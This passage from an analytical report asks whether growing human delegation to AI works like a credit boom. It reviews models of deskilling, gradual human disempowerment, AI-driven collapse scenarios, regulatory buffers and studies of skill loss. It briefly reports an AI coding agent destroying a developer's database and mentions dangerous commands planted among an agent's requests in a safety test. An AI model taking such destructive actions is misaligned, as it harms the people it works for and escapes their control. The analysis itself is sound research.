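After a bust, borrowers usually cut their debts. Meng argues that people who have just suffered an AI failure may do the opposite, because they still have to meet an output target. Suppose, for simplicity, that AI multiplies unaided output by 1 + a, where a is the share of work delegated. Someone with ability k = 1 who delegates half the work produces 1.5. If their ability has dropped to 0.9 by the time of the failure, they must raise a from 0.5 to 0.67 to produce 1.5 again. The extra delegation adds debt and erodes ability further, so the next failure does at least as much harm, a cycle Meng calls the false-correction loop.

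The loop occurs only if pressure for immediate output outweighs the value of recovering skill and people practise too little to offset the new debt. Without a binding target, lower ability would reduce AI use, as in Meng's first proposition. The loop therefore depends on competition for output, whereas perceived risk falls even without it.

A case at Amazon suggests the opposite. After a series of outages in early 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, a senior executive told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of its shopping site, and AI-assisted changes came under more scrutiny. Amazon took these steps even though it denied that AI had caused the outages. By contrast, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the company replacing human checks with automated ones. In its test, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6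 per cent of the dangerous commands planted among an AI coding agent's requests, and did worse as sessions went on, while an automated check caught 89 per cent. Anthropic was patching AI with more AI, as Meng predicts, but the patch appears to have made the work safer. The false-correction loop doesn't account for the possibility that dependence can grow while failures become rarer.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach the opposite conclusion from Meng about failures. In their model, people regain skill by doing the work themselves whenever the AI is unavailable, and periodic failures raise human ability 2.7-fold in their simulations. The two models assume different things about what people do during an outage. Radiologists get some practice if they read the scans themselves while the system is down, but not if their hospital switches to another AI supplier.

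Meng chose the model's numbers rather than estimating them from data. The main simulation runs for eighty quiet periods, and its values violate one of the model's own conditions. Extra debt has a positive long-run cost only if the weight people put on the next period, multiplied by one plus the rate at which debt compounds, is below 1. The simulation uses 0.95 for the weight and 0.10 for the rate, which gives 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045. The model is best read as a list of assumptions that would together make delegation behave like credit. Each would need evidence, starting with the assumption that ability falls at all. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that comparing heavy and light users of AI at a single point in time can't settle whether it does.

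### Debt, collateral, lender and bust

| | In a credit boom | In Meng's model |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | Money that borrowers owe under contract | Work that people can't check or redo unaided |
| Collateral | Assets whose prices rise in the boom | Unaided ability, which falls as people delegate |
| Lender | A bank that can refuse to renew a loan | None |
| Bust | Borrowers can't pay and sell assets, and prices fall | The AI fails or meets a task beyond it |

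Cognitive debt resembles financial debt more closely than it first appears, even though it has no schedule of payments like a mortgage's. Minsky counted as liabilities any commitments to pay money on fixed dates "or as conditions arise". An insurer has the second kind, since it collects premiums every month and pays out only when a house burns down. The hospital that ended its night radiologists' contract is in a similar position, since it saves money every month and faces a large cost only if the system fails. But an insurer knows how many houses it covers and for how much, while the hospital has no such record of what its staff can no longer do.

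Collateral fits the analogy much less well. A lender can sell collateral if the borrower doesn't pay, and its rising price helps drive a credit boom. Meng calls ability collateral because it determines how much a person gets out of AI. But nobody can seize ability, and it falls as delegation grows. If this decline affects delegation by reducing what people get out of AI, it restrains further delegation.

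The model has no lender. Users pay an AI supplier a fee, but the skills they lose aren't a debt to the supplier, which suffers no direct loss when those skills fade. In finance, a banker is supposed to be sceptical about a borrower's plans, which puts some limit on the boom, and a banker who loses confidence can end it by refusing to renew the loan. Dependence on AI has nobody whose job is to ask whether users could cope without the AI before they rely on it further, and no equivalent of the nervous banker who starts a panic.

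The comparison with a credit boom is weakest at the bust. For Borio, the boom "does not just precede the bust, it causes the bust". Borrowers who took on too much debt in good times can't pay, and their forced sales cause other borrowers to fail too. Growing delegation could cause some AI failures in a similar way. If too few people can check an AI's work, errors that someone would once have caught may spread until they do serious damage. But users' loss of skills doesn't make a power cut at a data centre more likely, even though it makes the power cut more harmful to them. Forced sales also have no obvious counterpart, since a hospital that can't read its scans doesn't make radiologists elsewhere less able to read theirs.

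### The case for the match

The resemblance is strongest while risk is building up, partly because of competition. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes companies that push engineers to produce more and more code with AI, partly because AI labs report dramatic gains. One Amazon engineer told her that some people had stopped reviewing the code. A manager who insisted on slower, carefully checked work would be in much the same position as the banker whom Borio asked to give up market share in a boom. The manager's team would produce less now and benefit only if a failure occurred, which might never happen.

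Competition doesn't always push this way. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models firms that decide how much to involve workers in tasks that AI already does better. A firm may keep workers involved because it needs a fallback. If workers can change jobs and the firm can't outbid its rivals on pay, it may also keep them involved to attract people who want to keep learning. But workers take their skills with them when they leave, so the firm doesn't get the full return on its investment. If workers care little about learning, firms invest less than they would if nobody could leave.

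A second similarity is that losses appear later than gains. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for code that works now but becomes more expensive to maintain over time. David Loker, an executive at the code-review company CodeRabbit, told Nolan that AI was producing it at "probably three to four times" the earlier rate. That is a guess from someone whose firm sells code review, but the problem itself is familiar. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models a similar delay for skill. In the model, effort builds skill and AI reduces the effort people need to make, so more AI help can lower long-run productivity if the lost skill outweighs the immediate gain. A company that measures only this quarter's output would see the gain and miss the loss, much as a bank in a boom records the interest on its loans before any of them default.

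People also seem to relax when nothing goes wrong. New users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the share rises with experience. That fits Meng's belief rule, but experienced users may also know better which tasks are safe, and the product improved over the same period. The programmer Simon Willison has highlighted a more worrying explanation from the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Organisations that relax a safety rule and suffer no harm come to treat the relaxed standard as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this pattern the "normalization of deviance", and it helps to explain the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. It may describe AI use better than Meng's formula does, because it doesn't require people to estimate a probability, only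 to stop thinking of what they do as a risk.

Delegation to AI is growing at the pace of a boom, at least in software. Anthropic found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with activity by coding agents more than doubled within months from late 2025. But fast growth alone doesn't make it resemble a credit boom, since any successful technology spreads quickly for a while.

### The case against it

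A credit boom ends because borrowers owe creditors money on set dates, but delegation to AI has no creditor and no due date. A speculative borrower has to renew a loan on a particular day, and if lenders are frightened that day, the borrower fails even if the underlying business is healthy. A person who relies on AI to cover a gap in skill faces no such deadline. An outage, an audit or an unusual task may expose the gap next week or in thirty years. Meng replaces the missing due date with an assumption that the chance of a crisis rises towards certainty as leverage grows. The comparison's strongest claim, that a long calm must end badly, depends on this assumption.

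Models without debt can also produce a slow loss of skill. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), people rely on AI more when it improves their short-run performance, and their skill depends on how much they use it. These two rules can lead people who start with different skills and habits to very different outcomes. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), people likewise choose between working alone, which builds skill, and working with AI, which erodes it. AI-assisted work also becomes less original, and so less valuable, as more people use similar tools, which limits adoption in a way that credit booms lack. Observing a slow loss of skill therefore wouldn't show that delegation works like credit.

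A more serious problem for the comparison is that AI has kept improving as people have delegated more to it, whereas Meng assumes that quality falls as reliance grows. In Meng's equations, better AI makes people delegate more, so dependence grows faster and rising trust no longer has to outweigh falling quality. Park and colleagues build their model around this effect. In their simulations, people keep most of their skills when AI is set at 80 per cent of human capability or less, but at 90 per cent, average human ability falls to about 16 per cent of its maximum. People in the model delegate because the AI is better than they are and because others delegate, without underestimating any risk or owing anything. The exact threshold deserves little weight, since they set the rate of forgetting in each of four fields from a single observation, but the basic point that AI's success alone can produce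 dependence doesn't rely on it.

Improvements in AI also weaken the link between dependence and crisis. In Meng's model, the chance of a crisis depends on leverage and on how concentrated the AI market is, but not on the quality of the AI, so more reliable systems wouldn't make a crisis less likely at a given level of leverage. Singh and colleagues handle this better by separating capability (how good the AI's work is when it functions) from reliability (how often it functions). Greater capability widens the gap between what people produce with AI and what they could do alone, while greater reliability makes them less likely to have to work alone. If reliability improves fast enough, people could go on relying on AI indefinitely, like a speculative borrower whose bank always renews the loan.

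## What if delegation never reverses and no crisis comes?

The main objection to treating delegation to AI as a credit boom is that delegation may never reverse or produce a crisis. The time dimension was designed for credit cycles. Regulators build buffers in a boom because they expect a bust, and Borio described the aim of macroprudential policy as limiting episodes of financial distress that cost the economy a lot of output. The spread of a useful technology doesn't follow this cycle. Countries that wired their homes for electricity didn't later give it up. Delegation to AI may likewise rise for decades and then stay high, and any harm could consist of people slowly losing their say over how society runs, with no bad year for a regulator to point to afterwards.

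### Losing influence without a failure

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen. In their view, economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, but more importantly because firms and states need human labour and judgement, and so have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a modern society without it. As AI replaces people's work, each of these sources of influence weakens.

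| Lever | Why it works now | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and spending | Firms earn money by making what people want | Less income goes to workers |
| Strikes | Firms lose output when staff walk out | AI does the work instead |
| Taxes | Governments need productive citizens | Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages |
| Security forces | Soldiers and police can refuse orders | Machines do more of the watching and fighting |
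| Law | Officials and judges use discretion | AI drafts and interprets rules that few people can follow |
| Votes | Governments need voters' support and cooperation | Politicians lean on AI for advice, and ignoring voters costs the state less |

The first row matters most for the economy. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Workers therefore earn and spend most of the money that guides what firms produce.

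Voters could use their political influence to make up for lost economic influence, by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would make people dependent on the state just when the state needed them less. It would also give the government economic leverage over its citizens, who used to have some over the government.

No single failure has to occur. A company automates its accounts because its rivals have, and a ministry automates benefit claims because it saves money. Students stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes it harder to keep people in those jobs. Each decision may be sensible on its own, as with Crockett's banks in a recession. GDP grows and public services may improve, so ordinary statistics look good. Finance has the same problem in a boom, but there the bust eventually exposes it.

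The best evidence comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and need little tax from their citizens. *Position* (2026) also relies on this comparison, and proposes a tax on AI use that governments would have to pass before they lose the incentive to look after people. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about the two Gulf states. Many of their citizens live comfortably but have little say in government, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Norway is a counterexample. It was a settled democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although it still taxes its citizens heavily. The link between taxes and political voice is probably real, but institutions that already work can survive a large income from sources other than tax.

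This kind of loss also differs from dependence, because it may happen even if the AI works perfectly and never goes away. Heavy delegation doesn't prove that people have lost influence, either. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reserve "permanent human disempowerment" for cases where people have also lost any realistic way to regain it. A city that lets AI run its buses hasn't reached that point if the council can still change the routes or hire drivers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, similarly treats an individual's deference to AI as harmful only if it distorts, for example, the person's picture of reality or their values.

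### Erosion that ends in a collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a slow path that does end in a crisis. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI weaken society's ability to recover, until some event tips it into permanent collapse. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and targeted propaganda have ruined public debate, and criminals can break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust what they see can't agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

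Kasirzadeh's scenario is much closer to finance. It has a build-up, a trigger and a way for failure to spread, and the build-up helps cause the bust, because years of worsening security make the attack possible. She makes the comparison with finance herself. She wants a network of bodies that would watch different sectors, share data and detect when the accumulated damage nears a critical threshold, much as financial regulators track systemic risk.

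But a credit boom looks safe while it lasts, whereas the world in Kasirzadeh's scenario gets visibly worse for years before the blackout. A regulator would hardly need a subtle indicator to notice the decline. It would be harder to decide how much damage is too much, and she leaves the thresholds to later work. She also answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by pointing to how tightly connected the world now is, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but most of that disruption passed, so it is weak evidence that the damage would be permanent.

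Some accounts conflate the two ideas. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as a weakening that ends when a critical event triggers a catastrophe. But in the pathway it works through, people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford to live, which can happen without a critical event. A warning system designed to detect such an event would miss this pathway.

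### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that both accounts portray society as too passive, with feedback loops that only make things worse and hardly anyone fighting back. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811–1812, and to the farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike partly over AI, and many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may organise better than weavers did. He also expects the United States, Europe and China to adopt AI at different speeds, and thinks the process could branch or reverse.

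Jedlička is right that a forecast of steady decline needs a reason why resistance fails. Kulveit and colleagues offer reasons, including corporate lobbying and automated policing, but say little about how a serious conflict would go. Jedlička's historical examples help his case less, because he accepts that their direct effects were often short-lived, and the machines spread anyway. If he is right about conflict, there may still be a political crisis between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has pushed aside, and a measure of lost skills wouldn't predict it.

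*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal on liability for AI agents, says that people can rely on ordinary politics because they will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. People do have those powers today, and Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue, but their argument is about how much influence those powers will give people later. The proposal's reply is most convincing while governments still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which is a reason to settle the rules early.

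There is also evidence that delegation can reverse. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) notes that organisations often withdraw AI systems. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible childcare benefit fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and the government resigned in January 2021.

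Withdrawing a system doesn't bring back the staff who used to do the work, or what they knew. Frimpong calls this "capability debris", though he admits the evidence is limited, since nobody has published an account of how Amazon's recruiters judged applicants after the company dropped the tool. These cases also concern single systems. An organisation can drop one after a scandal and still buy others, as banks can write off bad loans in the middle of a boom.

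AI's success could also cause a sudden shock. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of how firms combine people and AI, in which unemployment can rise gradually and then spike even though AI improves without any jump. The spike depends on the model's settings, so it isn't a forecast. But it does show that the path could be rough even without a credit-like bust, because employers may keep people on until AI improves just enough to make them unnecessary.

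### A model in which lost skill stays lost

The objection has a formal version in the model by Park and colleagues, which has no debt and needs no crisis. It describes what Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. The model follows human skill (H) and the share of tasks that people delegate (D), both between 0 and 1. K is the capability of the AI, on the same scale as human skill. Two equations give the rates of change:

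change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

change in D = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, skill grows through learning and shrinks through forgetting. People learn only from tasks they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill learn very slowly. Forgetting grows with delegation. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate.

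As an illustration, suppose people with skill of 0.8 delegate a tenth of their work to an AI of capability 0.9, with α and β set to 0.05 and γ and δ set to 0.5. In the first period, learning adds 0.0073 to skill and forgetting removes 0.0040, so skill rises slightly, to about 0.803. Delegation rises from 10 to 10.9 per cent. Anyone checking at this stage would find more AI use and no loss of skill. But at this level of skill, forgetting exceeds learning once people delegate more than about 17 per cent of their work, and delegation is rising towards that level.

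The equations can have two stable states, a skilled one in which people have full skill and delegate nothing, and a dependent one in which they delegate everything and have no skill left. The dependent state is always stable, but the skilled state is stable only if K is below 1. A tipping line separates the two, and where people end up depends on their starting point and on chance.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.594 at a K of 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. In these runs the AI was unavailable in about one step in twenty, which gave people a little practice. In a separate run with an AI that never failed, skill at a K of 0.90 ended at 0.127, so the loss doesn't depend on failures. While the AI works, measuring how much skill people have lost would require testing them without it.

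The sharp fall near 0.85 appears only in the simulation, which adds random shocks. Without them, people who start with full skill and almost no delegation keep their skills at any K below 1. The simulated people start with skill of about 0.8, so an AI of 0.85 is better than most of them from the first step. The location of the fall therefore probably depends partly on that starting level, as well as on the shocks to which Park and colleagues attribute it.

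The paper's claim of near-irreversibility has a similar weakness. The paper says that if society removed the AI completely, people with no skill would need about 2,000 time units to get halfway back. Solving its equation with its own settings gives about 92, because learning speeds up as skill returns. It also gives a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same ε. That is well within the simulation's 200 steps, so it doesn't support the statement that a decade of delegation would take centuries to undo. The second equation gives a stronger reason to expect dependence to last. As long as the AI is better than they are, people have no reason to stop delegating, so they never begin to relearn.

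The data don't show whether a threshold exists. The rate of forgetting in each field is estimated from a single observation, which almost any curve would fit. Park and colleagues also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, it accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation. But they measure delegation by how many people used the internet, and for most of that period pupils had no AI to delegate to. The average score across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by 28 points, 17 of them between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. Park and colleagues accept that these data can't establish a cause, and they call the threshold a hypothesis.

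The threshold would also be of little use to regulators as a warning, because AI has already passed it. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing an AI's score on professional and coding tests by that of human experts. GPT-4, released in March 2023, averages 0.86. On the medical licensing exam it reaches 1.00, the point at which the skilled state disappears. Doctors haven't lost nearly all their skill since then. The decline may be slow, but more likely, exam scores are a poor guide to how much of their work doctors can or will hand over.

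### Structural risk and the EU's buffer

Regulators already recognise risks that don't follow a cycle, which they call structural or non-cyclical. A country whose banks are several times the size of its economy, for example, carries such a risk in good years and bad. As first adopted, Article 133 of the European Union's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013) provided for a systemic risk buffer against long-term, non-cyclical risks, separate from the countercyclical buffer.

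The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/878* (2019) removed the article's reference to cycles. The amended article covers "macroprudential or systemic risks" that certain other rules don't, including the rules on the countercyclical buffer and on systemically important banks. *Special Feature C*, from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole, described the new version as more flexible because authorities could apply it to particular sectors. The ESRB kept the distinction itself, and in 2022 still wrote of "cyclical and structural systemic risks".

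One-way delegation fits the structural category better. Suppose the share of work that people delegate rises by three percentage points a year, from 10 to 70 per cent over twenty years. The filter behind the credit-to-GDP gap penalises bends in the trend, so its trend would match this straight line exactly. The gap would be zero every year, even as people became unable to do most of their work alone. Someone using a structural measure would look at the level, 70 per cent, and ask what would happen if the AI failed.

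The remedy would differ too. A countercyclical buffer is meant to be released in a downturn, and steady delegation may never have one. A permanent requirement makes more sense, such as a rule that people do part of their work without AI. Park and colleagues tested this at a K of 0.90. When people did a fifth of the work unaided, average skill was 0.305 instead of 0.159. They describe that as preserving 92 per cent more capability, but people would still have lost over 60 per cent of the skill they started with. Doing two-fifths unaided left skill at only 0.528.

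The structural category still covers only the risk that something might fail. The European Union's amended article defines the risk as one of "disruption in the financial system", with serious consequences for the economy. If disruption is extended to mean the failure of any system on which society relies, the definition covers a hospital that can't read its scans when its AI goes down. It doesn't cover the society that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where services run well and people have little say in them. A buffer against losses would have nothing to absorb there. Protecting people's influence is a job for tax, labour and constitutional law, and a macroprudential regulator could find the system sound while that influence disappeared.

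## What should be measured if dependence builds up over time?

Three measures could track growing dependence on AI. The first is the level of delegation, the share of work that people hand to AI. The second is the gap between that share and its long-run trend, a comparison regulators also make for credit. The third is the withdrawal loss, the difference between how well people do a task with and without AI. Meng's ratio of cognitive debt to ability is another candidate, but nobody can observe the debt directly. The withdrawal loss is probably the closest testable substitute.

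### Five years on three measures

Suppose an occupation hands 10 per cent of its cases to AI in the first year and another five percentage points each year after that. Suppose also that its workers become slightly more accurate when they use AI, while their accuracy without it steadily declines.

| Year | Share delegated | Gap from trend | Accuracy with AI | Accuracy without AI | Withdrawal loss |
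|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| 2 | 15% | 0 | 95.5% | 87.5% | 8 points |
| 3 | 20% | 0 | 96% | 85% | 11 points |
| 4 | 25% | 0 | 96.5% | 82.5% | 14 points |
| 5 | 30% | 0 | 97% | 80% | 17 points |

The steady rise to 70 per cent described earlier is a straight line, so the Hodrick-Prescott filter has no bends to smooth out and the gap is zero every year, for any λ. The gap is still zero if the filter uses only past data, because the early part of a straight line is also straight.

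The gap becomes misleading if growth slows. If the share reaches only 32 per cent in the sixth year, a trend held close to a straight line would stand at about 33.4 per cent, and the gap would be −1.4 points. A regulator would conclude that risk was below normal in the year when delegation was at its highest.

The withdrawal loss more than triples over the same five years. Out of 1,000 delegated cases, people with AI get 50 wrong in the first year and 30 in the fifth. Without AI, they would get 100 wrong in the first year and 200 in the fifth. An outage therefore doubles the number of errors in the first year and multiplies it by almost seven in the fifth.

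The level of delegation still matters, because the withdrawal loss applies only to the cases people delegate. Across all the occupation's work, an outage would add 0.5 errors per 100 cases in the first year (10 per cent of 5) and 5.1 in the fifth (30 per cent of 17), a roughly tenfold increase over a period in which delegation tripled.

The difference can also grow without anyone losing skill. If accuracy without AI had stayed at 90 per cent while accuracy with AI rose from 95 to 99, the withdrawal loss would have gone from 5 points to 9. Dependence would have increased, because an outage would reduce accuracy by more. In the table, 2 points of the 12-point increase come from better AI and 10 from lost skill. A tester should therefore publish both scores and not just the difference.

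The withdrawal loss is more like SRISK, which also estimates the damage in a bad state, than like the credit gap. But SRISK infers that damage from share prices, which are high in a boom and can make the damage look small. A tester measures the withdrawal loss by switching the AI off, which creates the bad state directly, so a long calm period can't make the loss look smaller than it is.

### How much do people delegate now?

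Official statistics mostly count use. The EU's statistics office asks firms with ten or more employees whether they use AI technologies such as text mining or speech recognition. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) puts the share that do at 7.7 per cent in 2021, 8.1 in 2023, 13.5 in 2024 and 20 in 2025, and Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) repeats the latest figure. A measure of the gap between this share and its trend would have risen in 2024, when growth accelerated. But if the share now climbs by six or seven points every year, the trend will catch up and the gap will close.

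The US Census Bureau asks businesses of all sizes every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7 per cent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 per cent in late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 per cent. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, noticed that since 19 October 2026 the question has used "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for AI. This second change seems to have made little difference. The share was 24.6 per cent in the last survey with the old wording and 25.0 per cent in the one covering the period to 1 November, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

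This American series is close to the steady growth in the worked example. Between November 2025 and early October 2026 the share rose from 17.3 to 24.6 per cent. The best-fitting straight line through those 24 surveys passes within one percentage point of every figure, and the last figure is 0.9 points above it. The gap would have stayed close to zero while use rose by more than seven points.

Measured levels of AI adoption vary widely with the definition used, even for the same country and the same few months. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from the end of 2025.

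| What the survey measures | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Workers whose firm uses large language models | 54% |
| Workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |

Large firms use AI more, and firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9 per cent of American firms but have 56 per cent of the employees. Allen thought that differences in whom the surveys sample and what they count probably explain most of the spread. Yet *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that weighting the bureau's survey by employment raises the figure only from 18 to 32 per cent. Much of the remaining gap to 78 per cent must have another cause, such as who answers the survey and what they think counts as using AI.

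None of these figures measures dependence. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69 per cent of firms use AI. But the executives averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week, and nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over three years. Most of those firms could probably carry on if they lost AI tomorrow. The survey would also count as a user a firm that has closed the department that used to do the work AI now does. It would count both hospitals from the start of the report too, the one that uses AI as a second opinion and the one with no night radiologists.

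A few surveys come closer to measuring delegation. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports a European Commission poll in which 42 per cent of small and medium-sized firms used AI or software that helps to manage staff, but only 2 per cent fully automated decisions.

Anthropic's *Economic Index* classifies conversations with its AI, Claude, by how much the user delegates. The share of "directive" conversations, in which the user delegates a complete task, rose from 27 to 39 per cent during 2025. This is only part of the automated share, though people sometimes quote it as the whole. Automation also includes feedback loops, in which the user sends the work back for changes with little other input. On this wider definition, the automated share on Claude.ai, the consumer product, fell from 49 per cent in August 2025 to 45 per cent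 in November (Anthropic 2026). Collaborative use made up 52 per cent in November and, according to the trade site PPC Land, 53 per cent in February 2026, which leaves at most 47 per cent for automation in February.

The automated share of Claude.ai use can fall even if nobody delegates less. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) described coding tasks moving from Claude.ai to more automated workflows elsewhere, which lowers that share. A conversation also isn't a fixed unit of work. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median blog-post session in Claude Code, its coding agent, had a single human prompt.

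Hours of work are a better unit, though so far the figures come from one unusual company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports six hours of work by interactive AI agents for every hour by an employee in August 2026. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. These figures give a sense of how little of the work staff could check, but they don't measure what staff could do without the agents.

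### Experts who lose a skill

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues, has done more than any other study to make deskilling a practical concern. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether a doctor used the AI, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before with those from the three months after. They measured the share of these examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. That share fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the introduction to 22.4 per cent of 648 after it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage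 points.

The comparison has no control group of doctors who never got the AI, and other things changed at the same time. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, against 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been busier. With the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of 734 examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved on their own before it arrived. If the AI helps at all, something besides lost skill probably lowered the rate, perhaps a healthier mix of patients. The study gives good reason to worry, but Park and colleagues also use it to set the forgetting rate for medicine in their model, and it is a poor basis for an exact rate of decline.

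From the same data, the estimated withdrawal loss in the second period is 2.9 points (25.3 minus 22.4). With so few examinations, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. A study would need more than 3,000 examinations in each condition to detect it reliably.

Aviation has a longer record, from automation that predates today's AI. Park and colleagues cite simulator studies of airline pilots, who often fly by hand for only 5 to 15 minutes of a flight. Between 38 and 44 per cent failed basic tests of whether they could keep track of the aircraft's situation, while their hand-flying stayed good. A test of hand-flying alone would therefore have missed the problem.

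Park and colleagues wrongly treat a 38 per cent failure rate as a 38 per cent loss of skill. If every pilot's score dropped from 75 to 68 and the pass mark was 70, all of them would fail after losing about 9 per cent of their score. They also convert a correlation between using satellite navigation and worse spatial memory into a decline of about 30 per cent, but a correlation doesn't measure the size of a decline. Of the four fields in their model, only medicine has a direct before-and-after measurement of experts, taken from those 19 doctors.

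### Novices who never acquire it

Experiments with learners give stronger evidence, because researchers can assign the AI at random. Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised it and then took an exam without help. Pupils who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than a control group with only books and notes, but 17 per cent worse on the exam. Pupils who used a version that gave hints instead of answers did 127 per cent better than the control group in practice and about as well on the exam.

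Adults who already had related skills showed the same pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, half with an AI assistant and half without. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The assisted group finished the tasks slightly faster, but the difference could have been due to chance. Their quiz scores seemed to depend a great deal on how they used the assistant. Those who left the coding or debugging to it averaged below 40 per cent, while those who asked it for explanations averaged 65 per cent or more. These groups were small, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so keener programmers may have both asked more questions and learned more.

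By contrast, in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with a purpose-built AI tutor and another in an ordinary class. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The researchers had designed it to take students through a problem one step at a time. Taken together, these experiments suggest that the damage comes from letting AI do the part of the work that teaches the skill, not from using AI as such. A statistic on AI use would not distinguish learners who let AI do that part from those who did it themselves.

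Asking people whether they are still learning is not enough to tell whether they are losing skills. The Turkish pupils who did worse in the exam didn't think they had learned less. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 68 per cent said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most were about as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic cautions that this doesn't rule out an erosion of skills.

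In these studies, only the experts have lost skill. Park and colleagues miss this when they fit a rate of forgetting to the Turkish exam results. Those pupils had never learned the material properly, and they took the exam straight after the practice, so their results can't show how skill fades.

The distinction affects what a test would show. Suppose 30 people retire each year from an occupation of 1,000, and 30 newcomers replace them. Without AI, the experienced staff score 90 and the newcomers, who trained with it, score 70. After ten years, the average has fallen to 84 (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 70), although no individual has got worse. A study that followed only the original staff would show no change. The remedies also differ, because experts need regular practice and newcomers need a period of training in which the AI doesn't do the work.

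A third possibility is that employers hire fewer newcomers. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic gave a smaller share of its technical openings to junior people as its use of agents grew. If other employers do the same, the remaining staff could all score well but be too few to take over when the AI fails.

### Why counts of incidents mislead

Counting AI failures would be much cheaper than testing people. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) used three language models to search 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents for cases in which people had relied on AI without checking it properly. The number of such cases rose as AI spread, and their share of all incidents did not fall over the decade.

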